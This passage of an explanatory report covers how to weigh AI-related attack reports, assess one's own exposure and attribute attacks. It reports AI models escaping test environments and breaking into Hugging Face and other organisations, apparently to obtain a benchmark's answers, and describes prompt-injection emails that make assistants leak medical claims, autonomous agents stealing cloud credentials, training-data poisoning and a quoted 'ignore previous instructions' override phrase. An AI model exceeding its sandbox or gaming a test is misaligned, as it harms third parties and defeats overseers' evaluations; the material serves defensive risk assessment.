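The number of reports equals the number of attacks times the share that are detected times the share of detected attacks that are published. If either share rises, so does the number of reports, even if the number of attacks stays the same. In this invented example, there are 200 attacks in both years.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 | 200 |
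| Share detected | 20% | 40% |
| Attacks detected | 40 | 80 |
| Share of detected attacks published | 25% | 50% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 |

Reports can quadruple while the danger stays the same, and real attacks can increase without any change in the number of reports. Suppose attacks double from 200 to 400 while better-hidden methods cut detection from 20% to 10%. If 25% of detected attacks are still published, the public sees ten reports in both cases.

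Both shares have probably been rising for AI systems. More companies now know to log prompts, more researchers run decoys, and new legal duties to report could add cases that companies would once have kept quiet. Collectors have also become more active. For example, part of the growth in ATLAS case studies came from a project to write more of them.

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 27 cases for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Attacks may well have become much more frequent, since AI models improved greatly over that time. But the count could also grow because a larger share of attacks is published. If there had been 1,600 attacks in each of the last two years, an increase in that share from 5% to 11% would have raised the count from 80 to about 176. The list cannot show how much each factor contributed.

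Proportions within a list are somewhat safer to compare than totals, because a general increase in reporting affects every kind of case. In the same ledger, AI itself carried out part of the attack in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). This rise is harder to explain by better reporting alone, although journalists and security firms may prefer to write about more automated attacks.

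The proportions of reported attacks are misleading when one kind of attack is much easier to notice than another. Suppose criminals steal 100 model keys and carry out 100 successful prompt injections in a year. If 30% of the thefts and 3% of the prompt injections become public, there will be reports of 30 thefts and three injections. Theft will then make up 91% of the reports but only half of the attacks. Nobody knows the real percentages, so we cannot tell which kind is more common even from a very lopsided set of reports.

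An organisation can depend less on other people's reports by planting its own bait. The insurer could put a fake cloud key in the mailbox that its email assistant reads, and treat any attempt to use the key as an incident. Such an attempt would be strong evidence that someone had read the mailbox or that the assistant had leaked its contents. If nobody tried the key, that would be weaker evidence that the contents had stayed private, because a thief who wanted medical claims might never use it.

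## What an attack on one organisation implies for another

An attack on one organisation is a warning to another if the same method could work there too. To find out, an assessor has to separate what was peculiar to the victim from what both organisations share. The parts of a risk that NIST distinguishes suggest a procedure in seven steps:

1. Grade the evidence that the attack happened and succeeded.
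2. Describe the technique and list its preconditions, meaning whatever it needed in order to work.
3. Check the preconditions against an inventory of the organisation's own models, agents, keys and suppliers.
4. Ask whether the attacker chose the victim or merely found it.
5. Revise the likelihood and the consequence.
6. Decide what to do.
7. Set a date for the next review.

The assessor can stop at step 3 if the organisation lacks something that the attack cannot do without.

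Suppose the insurer with the email assistant receives an alert from its ISAC. In the past six months, four of 60 similar insurers have each reported that an email with hidden instructions made their assistant send customers' medical claims to a stranger.

### Grading the evidence

News reports of the same event can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to automate break-ins. One case involved ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service whose customers also used Microsoft 365. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the compromise "gave access to" more than 2,250 customer environments. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*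 (2026) describe attempted sign-ins, and the IBTimes UK article adds that the number does not refer to confirmed breaches. An assessor relying on the Vanguard article could count 2,250 successes when the evidence supports only attempts.

The difference matters because attempts can rise or fall without a matching change in successes. *MAGIC* (2022) describes a method for estimating how many cyber incidents an organisation will suffer, which models the number of attempts and then the chance that each one succeeds. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) relays a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and security companies, most of which had seen attacks rise by 30–100% in October 2026, compared with a year earlier or with other months of that year. It also reports that the security firm Rapid7 saw 41% more attacks but no increase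 in critical incidents. A company that raised its estimate of successful attacks by 41% based only on Rapid7's increase in attacks would be making a mistake.

An attacker's own records need the same caution. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents searching for keys to AI models, but IBTimes UK reports that Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other systems.

The insurer's alert is better evidence than any of these because the victims reported the attacks themselves, each report describes data that left the company, and the ISAC knows how many members could have reported an attack.

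### What the attack needed

In late 2026, someone attacked three companies with the same tool and the same goal, and got very different results. One of them, the AI search company Perplexity, announced on 2 December that an autonomous AI agent had spent about two weeks trying to steal its cloud credentials. The attacker wanted to use two advanced models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which makes this attempted LLMjacking.

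Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026) reports that Perplexity found more than 10,000 files in public folders on a server the attacker was using. The files included working records of attacks on two other companies, which Perplexity calls Company A and Company B.

| Target | Weakness the agent found | What it obtained | Why it still could not use the models |
|---|---|---|---|
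| Perplexity | None | Nothing | It had no credentials |
| Company A | A customer's credential in the deleted history of a code repository | Control of the customer's workspace and temporary Amazon credentials | The credentials did not include permission to use Bedrock |
| Company B | An administration page open to the internet in a demonstration system | Local passwords and other secrets | The company's gateway to Bedrock refused the requests |

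The agent tried to trick Perplexity's link-opening feature into contacting internal addresses, and guessed the names of more than 3,300 files that might contain keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Attacker Bombards Perplexity with Thousands of Requests* quotes the company as saying that "outbound URL validation and authorization checks blocked every probe". That means Perplexity limited which addresses its software could contact and checked what each user was allowed to do.

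After these attacks, a fourth company can usefully check whether its deleted code history still contains a working credential, whether anyone left a demonstration system online, and which of its accounts can use expensive models. Knowing that an AI agent carried out the attacks helps it little. These weaknesses are common enough to be worth checking for, even though the whole account comes from Perplexity, which has an interest in showing that its defences held and has not named the other two companies.

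The assessor has to describe the preconditions at a useful level of detail. "The victim used AI" would fit almost everyone, while "the victim used version 4.2 of this assistant" might exclude companies with the same weakness. For the attacks in the ISAC's alert, the preconditions are the three parts of Willison's test: the assistant read email from strangers, could see medical claims and had some way to send data out. The third condition is deliberately broad because EchoLeak sent data out through an image rather than an email.

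### Checking the inventory

A company can use the preconditions only if it knows what it has. For each model, an inventory should record its source and file format. For each agent, it should record what the agent reads, what it can do and whose permissions it uses. Each key should have an owner, a spending limit and a list of what it gives access to. The inventory should also list suppliers, because an attacker may reach the company through them. According to Legal 500, the FBI found that attackers had used ARTEX to map relationships between companies and exploit weaker companies as a route into more valuable ones.

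Systems and credentials that nobody meant to keep are the hardest to find when compiling an inventory. An inventory of only the systems in daily use would have missed Company B's demonstration system, and a search of only current code would have missed Company A's deleted credential. Legal 500 recommends that companies include old systems and third-party connections in their inventories and scan code repositories for exposed secrets.

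Suppose the insurer's search finds a second assistant, an add-on the claims department bought from a supplier. It reads the same mailbox and can also send email. Two of the insurer's systems therefore meet all three preconditions, but its earlier risk assessment covered only one.

### Chosen or merely found

An attacker who scans the internet for open servers does not care who owns them. In the campaign that Amazon recorded, thieves used stolen model keys to pay for AI agents that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA. They could use any working key, whoever owned it. If attackers found a victim through a broad search rather than targeting it specifically, every organisation with the same weakness is a possible next victim, whatever its size or business.

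If the attacker chose the victim, the assessor has to ask why. A thief might target a particular insurer because it covers celebrities, and an insurer without famous customers would then have less reason to worry. The wording of the emails might help to show whether the attacker chose the victims. If the four insurers received identical messages with no names in them, the sender probably tried many companies. If each message mentioned a real claim and the employee handling it, someone had studied the victims.

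Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks the difference between attacks on valuable targets and attacks on other organisations is shrinking. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) summarises his argument that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. AI agents are now cheap enough to use on ordinary companies, and they can study a company's old subdomains, custom applications and code history in detail. He concludes that being obscure or running unusual software no longer protects anyone.

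If Roth is right, the insurer should be slower to dismiss a report just because the victim was bigger or better known. But his argument is about who gets an attacker's attention, and more attention does not always lead to more successful attacks, as Rapid7's figures illustrate. The attack on Perplexity is also inconclusive. The operator gave the agent the same goal at three companies, which suggests some selection. But according to NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026), Perplexity believes the server it found was only a small part of a larger operation. Nobody outside the operation knows how many other companies it targeted.

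### Which indicators carry over

Indicators are most useful to another organisation while the same attacker is still using the same equipment. Perplexity sent Companies A and B technical reports and indicators on 4 November, when both intrusions were still under way, so they could search for the attacker immediately. Even then, a list of addresses alone would have been of limited use, because the attacker used about 290 of them against Perplexity, along with more than 40 disposable accounts. Perplexity linked the accounts to one campaign by features they shared, such as email domains and the servers that received the results of their probes.

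Addresses also go out of date. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a list of four addresses that researchers examined alongside malicious models on Hugging Face, using data from the security firm NSFOCUS. The last recorded attack from one was in 2019, and from another in 2022. The other two had no attack dates and belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea. A company that blocked them might have stopped no attacks and cut off some legitimate researchers.

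Similarity hashing could find altered model files that an exact hash misses. One such method, TLSH, moves a five-byte window along the file, counts combinations of bytes and condenses the counts into a short code. Changing one byte affects only the few windows containing it, so the code stays almost the same.

Krawczyk and colleagues also discuss deep hashing, in which a neural network turns features of a model, such as its structure or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), into a string of ones and zeros. A program compares two strings by their Hamming distance, the number of positions where they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two positions, so their distance is 2. Real codes are much longer, and an analyst must decide how small a distance counts as a match. Allowing a larger distance catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless models.

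Model files make that choice difficult. Many harmless models are adapted copies of the same original, so they resemble each other. Malicious code may take up only a few hundred bytes in a file of several gigabytes, so a poisoned copy could look more like the clean original than like another poisoned model. Comparing any code in the file separately from the weights should help, but an attacker can rewrite the code.

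Prompts are even easier to disguise. A filter that searches for "ignore previous instructions" will miss "the guidance above is out of date, so please use this instead". Software that compares meanings could catch both, but might also flag an article about prompt injection, which is why Khodayari and colleagues had to check their matches by hand. Developers of such software need good examples to test it on, and some large collections are poor. Krawczyk and colleagues relay advice from an evaluation against using one set of 602,000 prompts, partly because it has no labels to show which prompts are attacks.

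Techniques last longer than any of these traces, because an attacker who loses a technique has to find another way to do the job. The insurer should still search its mailbox for the exact text of the four emails, but assume the next message will use different words.

### Revising the likelihood

Before the alert, the insurer expected 0.1 successful attacks a year on its assistant, or one every ten years, but had little evidence for this estimate. A gamma distribution can represent both the estimate and how firmly the insurer holds it. Gamma(1, 10) gives the estimate the same weight as one success in ten firm-years, where a firm-year is one firm observed for one year. If successes occur independently and at a steady rate, the insurer can update the distribution by adding the reported successes to the first number and the firm-years to the second. The new estimate is the first number divided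 by the second.

Sixty insurers observed for half a year give 30 firm-years of data. With four successful attacks in that time, the Gamma(1, 10) prior becomes Gamma(5, 40), and the estimate rises to 5/40, or 0.125 a year.

That calculation assumes that the 60 insurers noticed and reported every success. If they reported only one in four, their 30 firm-years are equivalent to 7.5 firm-years of complete reporting, and the estimate becomes 5/17.5, or 0.29. Scaling the four reports up to 16 successes would give 17/40, or 0.43, but that treats 12 guesses as observations.

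The other insurers may also differ from this one. Some may have let their assistants send email without approval or have more valuable claims. Statisticians can reduce the influence of borrowed data with a power prior. *hdbayes* (2025), which describes software for such analyses, credits the method to Ibrahim and Chen. The prior gives the borrowed data a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which counts them in full. At a weight of one half, the four successes count as two and the 7.5 firm-years as 3.75, so the estimate is 3/13.75, or 0.22.

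The weight of one half is a judgement. In principle the insurer could estimate it from the data, but *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that, for two common kinds of data, the usual method never gives the borrowed data full weight, however well the two datasets match. The insurer would also need a record of attacks on itself to compare with its peers', and it has none.

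The next table converts each estimate into the chance of at least one successful attack in a year and an expected yearly loss, assuming a success costs $2 million.

| Assumption | Calculation | Successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 1/10 | 0.10 | 9% | $200,000 |
| Peers report every success | 5/40 | 0.125 | 12% | $250,000 |
| Peers report one in four | 5/17.5 | 0.29 | 24% | $570,000 |
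| Peers report one in four and count half | 3/13.75 | 0.22 | 19% | $440,000 |

For a Gamma(a, b) distribution, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (b/(b + 1))ᵃ. In the last row, that is 1 − (13.75/14.75)³, or 19%. The expected loss is the yearly rate multiplied by the cost of a success.

The four reports by themselves barely change the estimate. The assumption about reporting more than doubles it, and the insurer has much less evidence for that assumption than for the four attacks. Even if all the assumptions are correct, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.46 successes a year.

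The estimate also depends on which insurers were victims. *hdbayes* allows a different weight for each set of borrowed data. Suppose 20 of the 60 insurers use the same kind of assistant and get full weight, while the other 40 get a quarter of that weight. The estimate is then 0.31 if three of the four victims are among the 20, and 0.20 if only one is.

The insurer should do the same calculation after six months with no reported successes. With one-in-four reporting and half weight, its original estimate would fall from 0.1 to 1/13.75, or about 0.07. A company that recalculates only when it reads about an attack will never count the periods without reports, so its estimates will tend to be too high.

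### What real reports leave out

Few public reports contain enough information for this calculation. News stories give the number of victims but rarely the number of similar organisations that escaped, so readers have no firm-years to use for the second number. Perplexity published the number of requests it received to the nearest thousand, but a reader cannot tell how many other companies faced the same attacker. Reports often omit the victim's losses too, and the insurer's $2 million is a guess that affects the result as much as the rate does. If the four victims had lost $3 million each, the last row's expected loss would rise to about $650,000 with no change in likelihood.

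The preconditions may be missing from a report because someone removed them to protect sensitive information. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners who prepare threat intelligence for others, and 17 named protecting such information as a difficulty. A detail that identifies the victim, such as an unusual combination of an assistant and a claims system, may also be what a similar company needs to recognise its own exposure.

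Recent periods also look safer than they were, because some reports have yet to arrive. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) and *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) adjust for this. The second studies breaches reported to US state attorneys general and uses a method from insurance. Analysts use the pace at which older breaches were reported to estimate how many breaches from recent quarters have yet to be reported. For instance, if 60% of reports usually arrive within six months, 12 reports after six months suggest a total of about 20. The method can't count attacks that are never reported.

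Repeated reports of the same incident can sometimes help estimate how complete reporting is. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) estimates how readily residents report local problems to a city. The first report of a problem shows that it exists, and the number of further reports shows how often people report such problems. Applying this method to the AI Incident Database, which has about four reports per incident, would require those reports to be independent. Four news articles based on the same company announcement amount to one report, and counting them separately would make reporting look far more complete than it is.

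### Deciding and setting a review date

The insurer is considering a rule that an employee must approve every email the assistant sends. The rule would cost $150,000 a year in staff time and, the insurer believes, prevent half of the successful attacks. Each successful attack costs $2 million, so the rule saves money if the insurer expects more than 0.15 successful attacks a year without it.

Before the alert, the rule would have saved about $100,000 a year. If peers report every success and are given full weight, the rule would save $125,000, which is still too little to justify adopting it. At the final estimate of 0.22, it would save about $220,000, so the insurer should adopt it.

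The insurer can then test how much that decision depends on its guesses. If peers still count half, the rule is worth its cost unless they report more than two-thirds of the successful attacks on them. If they report one in four, the rule is worth its cost even when peers count for only a fifth. Both guesses can therefore be quite wrong without changing the answer. The insurer's belief that approval would stop half of the attacks needs more scrutiny, since employees who approve hundreds of emails a day may stop reading them. Some measures, such as stopping the assistant from loading outside images, cost so little that the insurer can take them on the day it reads the alert, without a calculation.

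NIST advises organisations to decide in advance which parts of a risk to monitor and what will trigger an update. The insurer might schedule a review for three months later, when late reports about the same half-year will have arrived. It would bring the review forward if another insurer reported an attack or a supplier gave its assistant new permissions. At the review, it should start from Gamma(3, 13.75) and add only new reports, so it does not count the four attacks twice.

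*MAGIC* calls for a new assessment after a successful attack, because the victim will probably have changed its defences. Such changes also affect the insurer's next calculation. If the four victims and many of their peers have since restricted their assistants, a half-year with few or no incidents will be better evidence of the risk to companies that made the change than of the risk to one that did not.

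### How organisations have reacted

Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* reported on 9 February 2026 that the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had recently told employees not to use the AI agent OpenClaw at work. Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks* quotes Kakao as wanting "to protect the company's information assets". China's industry ministry urged organisations to review their exposure to the agent but did not ban it.

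These companies seem to have reacted to a demonstrated weakness rather than to a break-in at another company. ThreatCluster's *Korean Tech Firms Ban OpenClaw Due to Security Breach Risks* (2026) dates the first public code for exploiting OpenClaw's one-click flaw to 27 January and the Korean announcements to 8 February. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) mentions data exposure incidents but names no victim, and its summary is AI-generated.

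Reports about Meta need similar care. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw, but Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired article in which a Meta executive says he told his own team to keep the agent off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The same article reports that Jason Grad warned the 20 employees of his start-up that the agent was "currently unvetted and high-risk for our environment". A ban was easy for these companies because OpenClaw was new and few people could have depended on it. The insurer would find it much harder to give up an assistant that handles its daily mail.

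Meta's reported pause in its work with Mercor after the LiteLLM compromise is a clearer example of a response to an attack on another organisation. Mercor was a supplier, so Meta had to consider whether the attackers had reached Meta's own information and whether the same thing could happen to Meta.

The best-documented reassessment is Anthropic's in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing its own past evaluations "in response to this incident". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations* give the same sequence of events. Because the AI models were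 the attackers, Anthropic was reassessing the danger its tests posed to others, but it followed much the same steps as a company that fears becoming a victim.

Anthropic started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, as soon as it found signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, across six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. In each incident, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during what was supposed to be a simulation. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

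The review succeeded because Anthropic searched for any case in which a model could reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, but Claude had used an internet connection that Anthropic and its testing partner had left open by mistake. A search for the flaw in OpenAI's report would have missed all three incidents.

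## Who attacked, and whether it matters

OpenAI did not know at first that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and neither did Hugging Face, although its staff had already reconstructed much of the attack. Attribution means judging who carried out or ordered an attack. It covers three separate questions: which account or machine the attack came from, who operated it, and whether anyone sponsored the operator.

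Suppose the insurer traces an email containing hidden instructions back to a dentist's mailbox. The dentist's account sent the message, but a criminal who stole the dentist's password may have written it, and somebody else may have paid the criminal. The insurer can block the mailbox without knowing more. The police need to know who the criminal is, and a government that wants to impose sanctions needs to know who paid. A news story that an attack "came from" some country may mean only that a machine there sent the traffic.

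### How investigators identify an attacker

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a general method, based on published reports and interviews with investigators. Technical analysts work out how the intruder got in and what he did. Other analysts combine these findings with other information, such as the political situation, and develop competing explanations. Senior staff then judge who was responsible and why, and test the explanations for weak assumptions. Uncertainty usually grows during this process, because a server's records can show how somebody got in but rarely why.

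Many of the clues come from attackers' habits. US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 partly because their control servers were active during Shanghai business hours and inactive at lunchtime, at night and at weekends. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky suspected Spanish speakers behind a spying program because its code contained Spanish slang. An intruder can fake both kinds of clue. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence usually came from mistakes, such as reusing an old username.

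The security firm CrowdStrike linked several related break-ins to a unit of the Chinese army. A researcher noticed the username "cpyy" in the break-ins and used registration records to connect it to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder called "office", with pictures of military hats and a building in Shanghai. The researcher matched the building to the unit's headquarters. Rid and Buchanan find the evidence convincing but report that security firms disagree about how much weight such personal traces deserve.

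Governments can add evidence that companies lack. After intruders entered US defence and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old aerial images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have since become better at attribution, although it remains tedious.

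Investigators may also settle on the culprit they expected. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that local Shia activists attacked an oil company and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders.

### What "high confidence" means

Attribution is rarely certain. Rid and Buchanan quote Sherman Kent, a pioneer of intelligence analysis, who wrote that "estimating is what you do when you do not know". They therefore want governments and security firms to use graded language that shows how confident they are in an attribution.

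Analysts usually distinguish likelihood from confidence. "Likely" describes the chance that a judgement is true, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind it. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with a single informant might say, with low confidence, that a state probably ordered an attack.

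Confidence in one part of an attribution does not justify confidence in the rest. An investigator may be almost certain which server sent an attack, fairly sure which group rented it, and only guessing who sponsors the group. A report that rates the whole attribution "high confidence" hides those differences.

### Why attacks on AI systems are harder to attribute

Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner. If the thief resells access, as the Storm-2139 network did, the provider might trace harmful requests to the owner, who knew nothing about them, and still have to identify both the reseller and the customer.

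When attackers share tools, investigators lose another clue. Analysts once linked the spying program Duqu to Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, because the two had code in common that few people could have obtained. Anyone can obtain a freely available tool, so finding one is weak evidence of who attacked. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain group carried out an attack, and that this group uses a certain tool in 80% of its attacks. If the tool appears in only 2% of other attacks, finding it raises the probability to about 91%. If it appears in 60% of other attacks, the probability rises only to 25%. In a real case those percentages would be guesses, and Rid and Buchanan doubt that anyone can reduce attribution to a formula.

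The attack on Perplexity shows how hard it can be to identify an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, the operator used Cairn, an open-source testing program. Perplexity has not named him, even though it read the files on his server. The agents' working hours would not have helped much, because in one campaign a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours, with no breaks to suggest a time zone.

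Injected text does not identify the attacker. Anyone can copy a prompt injection from a tutorial or template, so two identical instructions may come from different attackers. A language model can also write the text in fluent English, without the slang or spelling mistakes that might once have been clues. Investigators have to rely on evidence of how the text arrived, such as the account that sent an email or the registration of a website.

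Poisoned training data may have been online for a long time before anyone notices its effect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) notes that poisoned examples can change a model's behaviour without leaving obvious traces in the finished system. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. An investigator would have to find a few hundred documents in an enormous collection and then learn who uploaded them, perhaps after the website had deleted its records.

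Banerjee and Aarne also imagine Chinese spies poisoning an AI programming assistant, whose maker discovers the problem nine months after the damage begins. In their real example, a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later used for training. The text let users get around the model's safety rules. The public can connect him to it because he helped write a published account of it, which a spy would not have done.

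### What helps investigators

AI companies also hold evidence that investigators of older attacks seldom had. A provider can compare the sign-up details, payment records and network addresses of its accounts. Perplexity linked its attacker's accounts by a similar comparison. Payment records may lead to a person, unless they paid with a stolen card or through a reseller. Rid and Buchanan likewise point out that a company that rents out servers may have registration details and logs.

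An attacker who uses an AI agent has to give it a goal, so the prompts can show what the attacker wanted. The agents' notes on the Perplexity attacker's server recorded his goal but not his identity. Perplexity warned that the agents might have overstated their successes, so the notes are better evidence of what he intended than of what he achieved.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the Hugging Face case, two companies each held half of the evidence. The intruders compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that the intruders had got in through a malicious data set, stolen credentials and moved between its internal systems. It also recognised that AI agents had carried out the attack, apparently with software built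 for security research, but did not know which model they used or who had set them to work. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

| Date in July | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | The public | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 17 | OpenAI, having read the news | It asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | OpenAI | Agents in one of its tests were behaving unexpectedly on its own systems |
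| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They were probably investigating the same attack |
| 21 | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that might have been harmed. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about a test of its models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at the time.

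The next day, OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files saved from an account that the agents had used for storage. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because the intruders had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

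The matching credentials were not conclusive on their own, since two attackers can steal the same password. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account during its investigation, and three matches were much harder to explain as coincidence. Until then, the server's name could have meant that OpenAI was another victim.

OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models had carried out the attack, and wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the link to Hugging Face emerged only when the two companies compared their findings. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first account as "the victim's view", which OpenAI later completed.

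OpenAI took longer to specify which models were involved. It first blamed a combination of models "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the company had mentioned only two of the models. In August, OpenAI's technical report named only those two as involved in the Hugging Face intrusion and attributed most of it to the unreleased model.

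An outsider could easily have misjudged who was responsible from the machines involved. The agents launched much of the attack from someone else's application hosted by Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Hugging Face had to amend its account to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal itself. Forlini writes that it did so "quietly". Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that companies should date their corrections so that readers can see what changed and why.

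Hugging Face eventually concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test that required them to find and exploit software flaws, and had targeted the company because it might store the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company qualifying this conclusion with "As far as we were able to infer". An employee also noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they asked it only to simulate the result. Before 20 July, an investigator could reasonably have attributed that caution to a patient spy.

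OpenAI set up the test and was responsible for it, but did not order its agents to enter Hugging Face, so the attack had no sponsor in the usual sense. An investigator who assumed that every intrusion is the work of a person with a motive would have looked for that person and found nobody.

In August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of how the two companies identified the attacker between 16 and 20 July therefore relies on what those companies have published.

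### GTG-1002 and its critics

In November 2025, Anthropic blamed a government for a spying campaign carried out with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. The intruders, whom Anthropic called GTG-1002, manipulated its programming assistant, Claude Code, into carrying out most of the campaign against other organisations.

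SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

Critics objected that the 13-page report contained no file hashes, network addresses, website names, sample commands or extracts from logs. Security firms usually publish this information when they expose a group. Without it, other companies could not search their own networks for the same intruders, and outside experts could not check Anthropic's conclusions.

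The complaint about searching is the stronger one. A list of addresses would have given the other targets something to look for, even if the intruders had already moved on. It would have done less to prove who sponsored the intruders, because an address only identifies a machine. To assess Anthropic's claim about China, an outsider would need to know why the company had ruled out criminals, a private contractor working for itself, and another country's spies posing as Chinese ones.

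Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold evidence. A group that learns how a provider recognised its accounts can avoid the same mistake, and account records contain personal information. Rid and Buchanan accept that publication can harm sources and methods, but argue that governments tend to be too secretive. In their view, more detail makes an accusation more credible, lets outsiders improve on it and helps other organisations defend themselves. The US indictment of the Chinese officers included few technical details but named six victims and described what the officers had stolen. A provider could similarly explain its reasoning and leave out the details that would help an attacker.

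Anthropic seems to have been well placed to know what the group had done with Claude, but less so to know who had ordered it. Its "high confidence" is evidence, because it had records that nobody else had. But a reader can't tell how much of that confidence came from those records and how much from the choice of targets, which others could interpret differently.

The qualification also disappeared as others repeated the claim. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that a "Chinese state-sponsored group" manipulated the model, but does not mention that the attribution was Anthropic's own judgement.

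People can use a label such as GTG-1002 to discuss a group without settling who sponsors it. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of malicious software, also lists a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse, with 37 such labels attached. If another provider described one of these groups in enough detail, readers could connect the two accounts even if neither company knew the group's real name.

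### Accusations of distillation

Complaints about distillation attacks are largely about who the attacker is. A provider that finds thousands of accounts copying its model's abilities will want to know whether a competitor is behind them. CNAS accuses "actors, including those in Chinese AI labs" of systematically querying American models and training rival systems on the answers. It does not name a lab or present evidence from a particular case.

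To support an accusation against a named firm, a provider would have to establish that the accounts belong to one operation, that the firm controls that operation, and that the firm used the answers to train a model. CNAS suggests that companies share signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of queries and coordinated behaviour across accounts. Those signs can show that the accounts belong together, but they are much weaker evidence of who controls them and no evidence of what happened to the answers.

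Payment records or network addresses might connect the accounts to the firm. The firm could still say that it was only comparing the model with its own, that an employee acted without permission, or that a reseller placed the orders for someone else.

Similar answers from the two models would not settle the matter either. People post language model output online, so a developer who trains on public web pages will pick some of it up without opening an account. A long series of queries designed to draw out one skill, followed by the same skill in the competitor's next model, would be better evidence. The best evidence would be the competitor's training records, which a provider is unlikely to see without a court order or a leak.

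The provider can defend itself without waiting for proof. It can close accounts that break its terms, limit how many queries a new customer may send, and check who is paying. But it needs to know the firm's identity to sue or to ask a government to act.

### What attribution changes

Hugging Face's response is good evidence that a victim hardly needs to know who attacked it to repair its defences. By 16 July, four days before anyone knew who was responsible, the company had closed the route the intruders used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These steps would have been right whether the intrusion came from a criminal, a spy or a badly supervised test.

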